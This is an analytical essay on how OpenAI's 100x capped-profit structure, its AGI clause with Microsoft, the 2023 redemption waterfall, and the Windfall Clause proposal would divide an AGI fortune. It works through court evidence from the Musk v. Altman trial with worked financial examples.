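# Capped profits, AGI clauses and windfall pledges: what they assume about the size and concentration of an AGI prize

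## What the arrangements are and what a concentrated AGI prize would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the work people now do for pay. Since 2019 companies and researchers have drawn up several contracts and pledges in case such a system earns its developer an enormous fortune. They share the idea of signing early, while nobody knows who will build AGI or whether it will make money. At that stage a promise to share the proceeds costs the signer very little, and it becomes expensive only if the signer grows extraordinarily rich. Two of these arrangements governed the dealings of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, with its investors. Another, the Windfall Clause, is a proposal by academic researchers that any AI company could adopt.

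OpenAI had been a nonprofit until March 2019, when it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. Any returns beyond the limits belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and expected, if it succeeded, to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

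The AGI clause was part of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019. Microsoft received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's rights would change or end. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports from court filings that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Unlike the cap, which limited how much money an investor could take out, the clause limited which systems Microsoft could use and sell.

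*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report by six researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reach about 1 percent of gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of all the world's economies. The share owed rises with profits on a fixed schedule. The researchers found no firm that had ever earned that much in a year; Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of GWP. OpenAI helped fund the work, and the report lists an OpenAI email address for its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe.

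### Why a nonprofit went looking for investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It wanted to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI 2015). Its articles of incorporation ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain, according to the journalist Hayden Field's summary in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Donors committed $1 billion at the start, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The donations came to $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), along with free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

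That sum soon looked far too small. The most striking results in AI were coming from systems that used the most computing power, and OpenAI later recalled that by early 2017 its founders had worked out that AGI might take "billions of dollars per year". In January 2018 Musk told colleagues that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, agreed that OpenAI's funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete. By 2019 OpenAI put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion, some seventy times the cash it had received in donations.

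OpenAI published its version of this history in 2024, when it wanted to restructure again and had a strong incentive to make the failure of the donation model look inevitable. But the emails of 2017 and 2018 support its account of the money. In one from September 2017, which complicates the story a little, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, had potentially offered a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Field's summary gives no amount. A gift close to $10 billion would have been far larger than everything OpenAI had raised.

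Selling a product was the other obvious way to fund the work. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, rejected it in the July 2019 announcement because it would have changed the laboratory's focus. OpenAI hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI, so an investor in 2019 had no earnings or product to value. OpenAI could offer only a share in the proceeds of AGI, and its mission required that most of those proceeds go to everyone else. The cap on investors' returns was a compromise that brought in a first round of more than $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

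The bargain depended on what counts as AGI. In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. The definition is based on how a machine performs at work that has a price, not on whether it thinks as people do, so AGI would by definition have a vast market. But it does not settle whether "most" means most jobs or most wages, or whether outperforming a person means doing the work better or more cheaply. Brockman's announcement of the Microsoft deal described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The Microsoft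 contract signed that year kept the Charter's economic version almost word for word, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

### A promise that costs little today

Economists call this kind of promise a contingent claim, meaning a right to money that exists only if a stated event happens. Suppose a company promises to give away half of any profit above $100 billion in a year, and has a 1 percent chance of ever passing that threshold. Pricing the promise also requires a guess at how much profit the company would make if it did. If it made $300 billion in a single year, it would owe half of the $200 billion above the threshold, or $100 billion. The expected cost is 1 percent of that, or $1 billion. If that year is thirty years away and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the promise costs it about $57 million today.

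Stock options work the same way, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper that preceded the full report, uses them as an analogy. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. Zuckerberg exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. The pay was absurd judged by the outcome, but it was reasonable in 2005 because the company would probably never grow enough to make the options worth anything like that much.

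The analogy also points to a weakness in such promises, which is that their expected cost can rise sharply while the wording stays the same. In the example, if the chance of reaching the threshold rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the expected cost before discounting rises from $1 billion to $50 billion, and the company has a much stronger reason to want different terms. Who can approve a change then matters as much as the original text. Under OpenAI's 2019 partnership agreement, changes to the company's structure needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it an effective veto. Only the nonprofit's board represented the public, for whose benefit the surplus was meant.

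Parties can also willingly agree to a cap while disagreeing about the odds of a giant AGI fortune. An investor who thinks such a fortune very unlikely expects to give up almost nothing by accepting the cap, while a founder who thinks it likely can believe the cap has secured most of it for humanity.

### Size, capture and the winner's share

Talk of a concentrated AGI prize conflates three quantities. Size is the total value AGI creates. Capture is the share of that value that AI developers keep as profit rather than pass on to customers through lower prices. The winner's share is the leading firm's share of the developers' profit. The leading firm's profit is the product of all three, so it can be quite ordinary even if AGI creates vast value, provided capture or the winner's share is small.

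For example, suppose a professional charges $500 for a task that an AI system can do with $5 worth of computing, and customers buy 10 billion such tasks a year. Each task that moves to AI creates $495 of value. Who gets that value depends on how many developers can offer such a system and how hard they compete.

| | One developer | Three developers that avoid undercutting each other | Four developers in a price war |
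|---|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $400 | $400 | $6 |
| Value created per year (size) | $4.95 trillion | $4.95 trillion | $4.95 trillion |
| Customers' savings | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $4.94 trillion |
| Profit of all developers | $3.95 trillion | $3.95 trillion | $10 billion |
| Capture | 80% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Winner's share | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| Leading developer's profit | $3.95 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $2.5 billion |

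Size is the same in every column, yet the leading firm earns over 1,500 times as much when it is alone as it does in the price war. (At $6 customers would surely buy more tasks than at $400, so the table understates what they gain from competition.)

OpenAI's arrangements and the Windfall Clause would work differently in these three worlds. If GWP is rounded to $100 trillion, the lone developer and each of the three comfortable rivals would earn more than 1 percent of it, the level at which O'Keefe and colleagues begin to call profits a windfall. A firm in the price war would fall far short of that level. If that firm were OpenAI with its original caps, it would pay its investors for years before the nonprofit received anything. Under the 2019 definition, the AGI clause depended on what the technology could do, so it could have taken effect in all three worlds.

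The OpenAI announcement of March 2019 does not clearly distinguish returns above the cap, which go to the nonprofit, from the value OpenAI expected to create. That value could be enormous without returns ever reaching the cap. *The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman and Sutskever published alongside the announcement, describes a network of AI doctors offering excellent diagnoses to everyone at very low cost. In that case, patients would get most of the gain through the low price, and the nonprofit would have little left to distribute.

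The likelihood of the price war depends partly on the cost of building the system, which the table leaves out. A developer that had spent $10 billion, OpenAI's 2019 estimate, would need four years at $2.5 billion a year to earn it back, without counting interest or the cost of the next model. Some rivals would give up, and the survivors could raise their prices. O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on a mechanism of this sort. They argue that economies of scale favour a few large firms where serving one more customer costs little. They add that a machine-learning system may apply what it learns in one field to another, which would favour a firm that holds data from many industries.

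The researchers also give reasons to doubt that one firm would dominate. If abilities prove hard to transfer between fields, each industry may end up with its own monopoly. If algorithms come to need less data, or privacy law restricts its use, having the most data becomes less of an advantage. These arguments are mostly about data, although OpenAI had turned to investors because of the expense of computing power. The researchers called extreme concentration unlikely but plausible, which was enough for a pledge that costs little unless such concentration occurs.

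### The dates, and how the terms came out

- March 2019: OpenAI sets up OpenAI LP, the company with capped returns.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion, and OpenAI agrees to license it technology short of AGI.
- January 2020: O’Keefe and colleagues publish the full Windfall Clause report.
- January 2023: Microsoft commits a further sum, $10 billion by GeekWire's account. OpenAI (2023) stresses that it remains a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. An agreement of that year reportedly ties AGI to a profit figure of about $100 billion.
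- October 2025: OpenAI's for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ordinary shares replace the capped returns, and Microsoft (2025) reports a stake of roughly 27 percent. An independent expert panel must now verify any declaration of AGI.
- April 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces that its revenue payments to Microsoft will run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

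Much of the detail behind these dates was not public at the time. OpenAI announced that there would be a cap and gave the first-round multiple, but the 2023 agreement with Microsoft stayed confidential. The profit figure became public only in December 2024, when the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Many other terms became public through a lawsuit by Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission and also named Microsoft as a defendant. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had brought it too late.

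Before the trial, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including emails in which Microsoft executives weighed the deal. Microsoft's 36-page 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit, nearly seven years after the companies announced their partnership. On 11 May 2026 the court heard that Microsoft's planning papers from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investments (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). GeekWire cautions that the filings it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The filings are strong evidence of what the contracts contained, but weaker evidence of why the parties signed them.

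## OpenAI's 100x cap of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without managing it. The OpenAI nonprofit was the general partner. The limited partners were outside investors and OpenAI's staff, who received stakes similar to the stock that start-ups give their employees. The partnership did the research and employed most of OpenAI's people, about 100 in all. The nonprofit kept its educational programmes and some policy work.

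Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter came before their returns, even if that cost them their whole stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. It also said it was willing to merge with another project, and to pay investors less or nothing, if that would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise.

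The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all payouts. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold a stake. One member was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a foundation's stake counted as the director's own.

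### How the cap worked

Each limited partner agreed its own cap with OpenAI in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. OpenAI called this "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Microsoft invested in July 2019, after the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's multiple, according to Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019).

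The technology news site TechCrunch expected the nonprofit to spend any surplus above the caps on educational programmes and advocacy. OpenAI announced no formula for passing the money on to the public, although it was preparing for sums that could be far larger than any charity had ever handled.

The University of Michigan put $20 million into one of OpenAI's earliest rounds, before Microsoft invested. A document from the Musk trial gave the stake a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, according to Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion*. Once the university had received that amount, OpenAI would have finished paying it. The amount is exactly 100 times the investment, so it includes the original $20 million, and Michigan could gain at most 99 times its money.

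Some news reports treated the limit as the value of the stake. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT* valued the stake at $2 billion "now", and the Miami Herald carried an estimate that it would be worth that much when OpenAI went public. But under the 2019 terms, $2 billion was the most the university could receive, and it might have received nothing.

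The same trial document listed other early investors. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation each put in $50 million. A fund of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman had just left, put in $10 million, and the trust of former Google engineer Paul Buchheit put in $3 million. With Michigan's money, the total was $133 million. If all five investors had the 100x multiple, their combined limit was $13.3 billion. If OpenAI had never raised money again, the nonprofit would have owned all profit above that amount, except what was due to employees.

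### What odds would justify the bet

The 2019 cap did not vary with time, so the annual return from a 100x payout depends on how long the investor waits. A payout of $100 for every $1 invested works out to about 151 percent a year over five years, 58 percent over ten and 26 percent over twenty.

Whether the offer was generous depends on the chance of getting it. Suppose that success pays the full cap and failure pays nothing. With a 1 percent chance of success, $1 invested brings back $1 on average, and the investor breaks even. Investors in risky companies want much more than that. If they require an average of 20 percent a year for ten years, each $1 has to grow to about $6.19, and the chance of success has to be about 6 percent. The general formula is

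p = (1 + r)^T / M

where p is the chance of success needed, r the annual return the investor requires, T the number of years until payment and M the multiple at which the cap is set. Applied to lower caps, the formula gives much higher chances.

| Cap | Annual return if OpenAI pays in full after ten years | Chance of success needed to break even | Chance needed to average 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
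| 100x | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| 20x | 35% | 5% | 31% |
| 10x | 26% | 10% | 62% |
| 7x | 21% | 14% | 88% |

TechCrunch suggested at the time that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. A cap that low would have been much harder to sell to investors. An investor who wanted 20 percent a year would have needed to believe OpenAI had almost a one in three chance of paying the full 20x, or better than even odds of paying the full 10x. OpenAI had no product, and Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that several AI experts believed AGI was decades away or further.

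OpenAI's first investors could have put the chance of AGI below 6 percent and still had reason to invest. The 6 percent figure leaves out every outcome between total failure and the full cap. If an investor also saw a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would become a decent ordinary business and return ten times the money, the chance of the full 100x would need to be only about 4 percent. An investor could also reach the cap without AGI, since it applied to returns from any source.

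The price of a capped stake also doesn't show what investors thought about the very largest outcomes. Suppose one investor thinks OpenAI would be worth 100 times its early price if it succeeded, and another thinks it would be worth 10,000 times. If they agree on the chance of success, both should pay the same for the stake, because neither can collect more than 100x. But the nonprofit gets nothing if the first investor is right, and about 99 percent of the proceeds if the second is. The investors' willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that there would be a fortune for the cap to share.

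Some of the investors may also have accepted worse odds than a purely financial investor would. Hoffman invested through a charity, and OpenAI described its backers as "mission-aligned". Michigan, by contrast, could afford a risky investment because it was using a small part of a very large endowment ($17.9 billion by 2025).

The offer is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), a post he had written the day after the announcement, the AI researcher Alex Irpan judged the new structure consistent with a belief that AGI could come fairly soon, from a great deal of computing power and a few new insights. A company that believed this would need money for hardware and staff, and would have to give investors a reason to provide it. But a company that did not believe it and only wanted to raise money could have made the same offer. Irpan thought this was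 the real source of the quarrel, because the critics understood OpenAI's argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it.

His own forecast in 2019 was a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2045. An investor who had to wait until then for the full 100x would have earned slightly less than 20 percent a year even if success had been certain. On that timeline, the investment made financial sense only if OpenAI could earn a lot of money before reaching AGI or the investor would accept a lower return.

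### Altman's reason for having a limit

Sam Altman explained the cap in a 2019 interview with TechCrunch, saying that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", which "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In physics, an event's future light cone is every place and time that a signal from it could reach, so Altman meant more or less everything of value from now on. The journalist Garrison Lovely later quoted the remarks, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

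Greg Brockman similarly argued that a successful OpenAI would create far more value than existing companies, and that "all but a fraction" of that value would go back to the world. OpenAI told Kahn in July 2019 that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of its value would go to humanity.

Altman's argument is a good reason to have a cap but gives little help in choosing its level. If a company could capture a large part of all future value, almost any cap would keep its investors from owning that much. The $13.3 billion owed to the five early investors under a 100x cap is about 0.01 percent of one year's GWP, rounded to $100 trillion. Under a 1,000x cap they would be owed $133 billion, still only about 0.1 percent. The level of the cap must have had some other basis, most likely the return investors would demand for taking the risk.

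In October 2019 Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion a year. The cap had to reassure the public without deterring investors who might supply that much money, and some people were bound to think it too high.

### The objection that the cap was too high to matter

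The press soon raised this objection. TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion, and said it could see why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* argued that OpenAI now existed in part to enrich venture capitalists, and put the word "caps" in quotation marks. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) called the new company a "chimerical entity".

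*OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Karen Hao's 2020 investigation of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, mentions other critics who called the 100x cap a ploy to promote exaggerated expectations. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that promises not to pay investors more than 100 times their investment implies that it might otherwise do so. It is hard to test, because the founders would have announced the same number whether they were sincere or cynical.

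Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also had doubts. She wrote in a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found among the court filings, that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was very constraining or very altruistic. Her opinion deserves some weight because she was writing privately to colleagues who were deciding whether to invest, and she had every reason to notice a limit that would cost Microsoft money. She was also looking at the cap in dollars, which make its size easier to see than a multiple does. Even a 20x cap on a $1 billion investment allows a payout of $20 billion.

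OpenAI's defenders can answer that the cap is meant to matter only if profits are extremely large. Suppose OpenAI had to pay only the five early investors, who put in $133 million, before the nonprofit. If it had $10 billion to distribute over its whole life, a 100x cap would give all of it to the investors, while a 20x cap would give them about $2.7 billion and leave $7.3 billion for the nonprofit. If it had $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get 98.7 percent under the 100x cap and 99.7 percent under the 20x cap.

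The multiple matters a great deal if OpenAI becomes a successful ordinary company, and hardly at all if it earns the kind of fortune that Altman described. People who thought AGI was a fantasy cared about the ordinary case. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, called OpenAI "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project", and anyone who shared that opinion would have expected no surplus above the cap. People who took AGI seriously could reasonably think that the cap gave the public nearly all the profit that mattered.

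The defence is weaker once OpenAI needs more money, because the nonprofit's share depends on the total of all the capped claims ahead of it. OpenAI did lower the multiple, as it had said it would, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", apparently referring to new investors. But the amounts invested grew much faster than the multiple fell. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion by early 2023, and the $92 billion return that Bloomberg Law found in its planning papers is roughly seven times that. The five early investors had a multiple fourteen times as high, but their limits totalled only $13.3 billion.

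This ambiguity matters for Elon Musk's 2026 court testimony. He had testified that OpenAI would not be breaking its agreements to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, reminded him of this during cross-examination on 30 April, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Ortutay 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). If the cap was "super high", he added, then OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

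Musk's answer is partly right about incentives. Until investors reach the cap, they gain as much from each extra dollar of profit as they would in any other company, and a 100x cap could take a very long time to reach. But OpenAI LP also differed from an ordinary business in that its investors had agreed the mission could override their returns, and a nonprofit board decided when to pay them. A very high cap makes those protections more important, because investors still have the usual reasons to push against them.

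Musk also gave no number, and it is unclear whether he would judge a cap by its multiple or by the total payout. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's cap fell sharply as a multiple, but the total that investors could receive rose sharply. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury rejected the suit as too late without ruling on its merits, so the court never had to settle the matter.

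A cap meant for extreme profits has to last until those profits arrive. Irpan's post relayed a worry from OpenAI's critics in March 2019, who had just watched a nonprofit become a capped-profit company and asked how anyone could know that 100x would not become 1,000x. OpenAI had left room for changes, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, which have no upper limit. Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of that decision, argues that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. In those futures, even a 100x cap would have cost the first investors almost everything above their limit.

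## Redemption amounts and payment order in OpenAI's 2023 terms

By January 2023 OpenAI had turned its caps into claims with target redemption amounts, such as the $2 billion listed for Michigan, and had set the order in which it would pay them. The investors' claims were now in a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced the 2019 partnership.

### The claims in dollars

According to a January 2026 ruling in the Musk case, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 for a return of up to $20 billion, $2 billion in March 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023 for up to $60 billion. In total, it could receive up to $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times its investment.

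The 2019 multiple that OpenAI had kept private was therefore 20, and Microsoft accepted it four months after OpenAI announced the cap. So OpenAI could sell a 20x cap, at least to a company that was also getting a licence to OpenAI's technology and a large cloud computing customer.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk at the trial on 7 May 2026 that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every claim in full. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported his breakdown. The nonprofit had its own listed claim of $6.08 billion in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The claim was 100 times that value, the same multiple the first-round investors received.

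The largest claim belonged to OpenAI's staff. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the court filings, gives a target of $150 billion for Aestas, the company that held the employees' stakes. On 11 January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported the same figure as the limit for venture capitalists who were then buying stakes from employees. Two weeks later, Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported it as the joint limit for outside investors and employees. These accounts are consistent if the buyers took over part of the employees' claim.

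| Holder | What it put in | Target redemption amount | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | 33% |
| Employees, and investors who bought their stakes | Mostly work | $150 billion | 55% |
| Michigan and the four other early investors | $133 million | $13.3 billion, if all had 100x | 5% |
| The nonprofit | Property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 2% |
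| Other holders (by subtraction) | Unknown | $13.6 billion | 5% |
| Total | | $275 billion | 100% |

In her ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited a similar total from an OpenAI representative's testimony, a profit cap "north of $250 billion". She placed the figure in her account of 2019, but it fits 2023 better because the employees' $150 billion dates from January 2023 and two-thirds of Microsoft's limit came from the round it agreed that month. She found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap.

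### Who stood ahead of whom

A payment order decides which claims OpenAI pays first. Investors call it a waterfall, because money reaches the lower levels only after it has filled the ones above. Kahn, working from documents that Fortune had seen, described four steps:

1. OpenAI's first investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 percent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
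3. Microsoft's share drops to 49 percent until it reaches the $92 billion limit. Other investors and employees also take 49 percent, until they reach $150 billion.
4. The nonprofit receives everything that is left.

The ruling's three limits add up to exactly $92 billion and cover everything Microsoft could redeem, including its original investment. The ruling is a better guide than Kahn, who called the $92 billion a profit, which would put Microsoft's total receipts at $105 billion.

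The two 49 percent shares in step 3 leave 2 percent. Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, reported on 10 January that this 2 percent went to the nonprofit. If so, the nonprofit would have collected its small listed claim at the same time as the investors and waited until the end only for the residual.

The reports also leave some doubt about when the residual began. Gonzalez Rogers and Schizer both put it after all the investors' claims, and their account is more reliable than Kahn's because both had access to the evidence in the case. Kahn wrote that Microsoft's and the investors' shares would revert to the nonprofit once they hit their caps. Taken literally, this means the nonprofit would take over Microsoft's 49 percent as soon as Microsoft reached its limit, while OpenAI was still paying the employees.

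The accounts also differ on how much the early investors would receive before Microsoft. In the documents that Fortune saw in 2023, "first close partners" got their principal back before anyone else, which comes to $133 million for the five known investors. According to Particle.news, a trial exhibit put Michigan and other early backers ahead of Microsoft in any distribution, and its summary does not limit this priority to their principal. If the priority covered their whole claim, $13.3 billion would have been paid out before Microsoft received anything.

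On 23 January an anonymous source told Fortune (2023) that Microsoft would get nearly half of OpenAI's returns up to a predetermined cap. The source did not mention the 75 percent step, probably as a simplification.

### Three payouts

The payment order matters most when there is too little money to pay everyone in full. The table below assumes that OpenAI pays out a fixed sum over its whole life and, for now, that the limits do not rise each year. Step 1 repays only the early investors' principal. The reports do not say who receives the other 25 percent in step 2, so the table gives it to employees and other investors. Step 3 follows the Semafor split, and the residual follows the reading given at the trial. Once a group reaches its limit, any further money goes to the groups that have not reached theirs.

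| Total payout | Microsoft | Employees and all other investors | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $53.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 1.7% |
| $275 billion | $92 billion | $176.9 billion | $6.1 billion | 2.2% |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $176.9 billion | $731.1 billion | 73% |

In the first row, the early investors receive $133 million first. Microsoft then receives 75 percent of payouts until it has collected $13 billion, which takes $17.3 billion in total and gives the others $4.3 billion. That leaves about $82.5 billion for step 3. Microsoft and the other investors each take 49 percent of it, or $40.4 billion, and the nonprofit takes $1.7 billion.

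The 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to a profit of roughly $100 billion. OpenAI could have earned and paid out that much, with less than $2 billion going to the nonprofit.

The assumptions about the split affect only the first row. If the early investors received their full $13.3 billion first, Microsoft's share of the $100 billion would fall to about $47 billion and the nonprofit's to $1.4 billion. At $275 billion and above, every claim is paid in full, so the order of payment doesn't matter.

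The timing of the residual matters much more in the middle of the range. Under the literal reading of Kahn, Microsoft would reach its limit at a total payout of about $179 billion. The nonprofit would then receive about half of each further dollar, and by $275 billion it would have collected about $52 billion, compared with $6 billion under the other reading. By $1 trillion the two readings give the same result again.

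Investors and staff were to receive almost 98 percent of the first $275 billion, and the nonprofit was to receive the remainder and everything paid out after that. The nonprofit would have reached half of the total only once OpenAI had paid out about $538 billion.

### The 20 percent increase

Microsoft's $60 billion limit for the 2023 round was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025, according to FindLaw's text of the ruling. Accounts of the trial describe broader increases. Luciano-Adams reported that the 20 percent increase applied to Microsoft's entire $92 billion, plus an inflation adjustment, until OpenAI had paid the target. Schizer described annual increases for investors in general.

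Five increases of 20 percent multiply a claim by about 2.49. The total would therefore grow from $275 billion to $684 billion if every claim rises, but only to $364 billion if just Microsoft's $60 billion does. The next table assumes that OpenAI pays nothing out in the meantime and ignores inflation. For each date, it also shows what the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI then paid out $1 trillion.

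| Date | All claims, if every claim rises | The nonprofit's part of $1 trillion | All claims, if only the $60 billion rises | The nonprofit's part of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | $275 billion | $731 billion | $275 billion | $731 billion |
| January 2025 | $330 billion | $677 billion | $287 billion | $719 billion |
| January 2027 | $475 billion | $535 billion | $319 billion | $687 billion |
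| January 2029 | $684 billion | $331 billion | $364 billion | $642 billion |

Inflation of 2.5 percent a year would raise the $684 billion to about $774 billion. If OpenAI had paid nothing by January 2032, the broad version of the increase would raise the claims above $1 trillion even without inflation, so a $1 trillion payout would leave no residual.

The projected return increased with time. The increase would have applied equally in a year when OpenAI's models lost ground to a competitor, and the only way to stop it was to pay. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'*, however, described the return as compounding while the models became more commercially valuable.

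An unpaid claim of this sort resembles a loan at 20 percent interest. If the increase applied to the entire unpaid balance, the first rise on $275 billion would add $55 billion, and OpenAI would have had to pay out more than that every year to reduce the balance. If only Microsoft's $60 billion grew, OpenAI would have had to pay more than $12 billion.

Investors had a good reason to ask for an increase like this, since the longer they wait for a fixed limit to be paid, the lower their annual return. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had a limit of 6x. If, as before, we assume that OpenAI pays either the full limit or nothing, an investor who wants to average 20 percent a year would need a 41 percent chance of full payment after five years. After ten years, even certain payment would fall just short of that return. With the increase, the chance needed is 20 percent whether OpenAI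 pays in January 2028 or January 2033.

The annual increase in investors' limits protects them from delay at the nonprofit's expense, because it raises the amount that must be paid out before the nonprofit receives its residual. If every claim rose by 20 percent a year, the nonprofit's share of the total could hold steady only if the sum available for payout grew at the same rate. OpenAI might well have achieved that for a while by reinvesting its profits. But investors with rising limits have little reason to mind if reinvestment takes longer than planned, even though the delay could reduce the nonprofit's share.

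### Schizer's criticism and Nadella's reply

Schizer told the jury that a charity may bring in for-profit investors but must protect its own economic interests. He said the arrangement must not be one that "makes other people rich but doesn't sufficiently fund the nonprofit". He compared Microsoft's $92 billion with the nonprofit's $6.08 billion and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important. He added that the annual increases would reduce the residual, which was supposed to be the nonprofit's main reward.

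The nonprofit got much better terms than Microsoft per dollar contributed. Microsoft put in $13 billion, more than 200 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's property, but its claim was only 15 times the nonprofit's. The nonprofit also had the residual, which the 2.2 percent figure leaves out.

Whether the nonprofit's claim was fair then depends on whether $60.8 million was a fair price for what it contributed. According to the ruling, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, and all of its employees, into the for-profit company after March 2019. The nonprofit had received $137 million in cash donations. Research is not always worth what was spent on it, but the first investors were paying for the researchers and their work. At 100x, each extra $10 million in the valuation would have added $1 billion to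 the nonprofit's listed claim. A valuation of $920 million would have given it the same claim as Microsoft.

Schizer's point about the increases is stronger. The nonprofit agreed to be paid last on the understanding that it would receive whatever remained, and the yearly increase reduced that remainder without bringing in any new money.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified four days later. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board. The memo included the $92 billion figure and, in a footnote, the 20 percent increase. Molo noted that the increases would more than double the sum in under four years. Nadella answered, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" He said Microsoft had also spent heavily beyond the $13 billion and had given OpenAI scarce computing power that its own AI teams could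 have used.

Molo's arithmetic works only if the increases applied to the whole $92 billion. If they applied only to the $60 billion, four increases would have raised Microsoft's limit to about $156 billion. Several news reports described the $92 billion as Microsoft's projected return, which makes the deal look safer than it was. Under the contracts, it was the most Microsoft could receive, and Nadella was right that the company might have received nothing.

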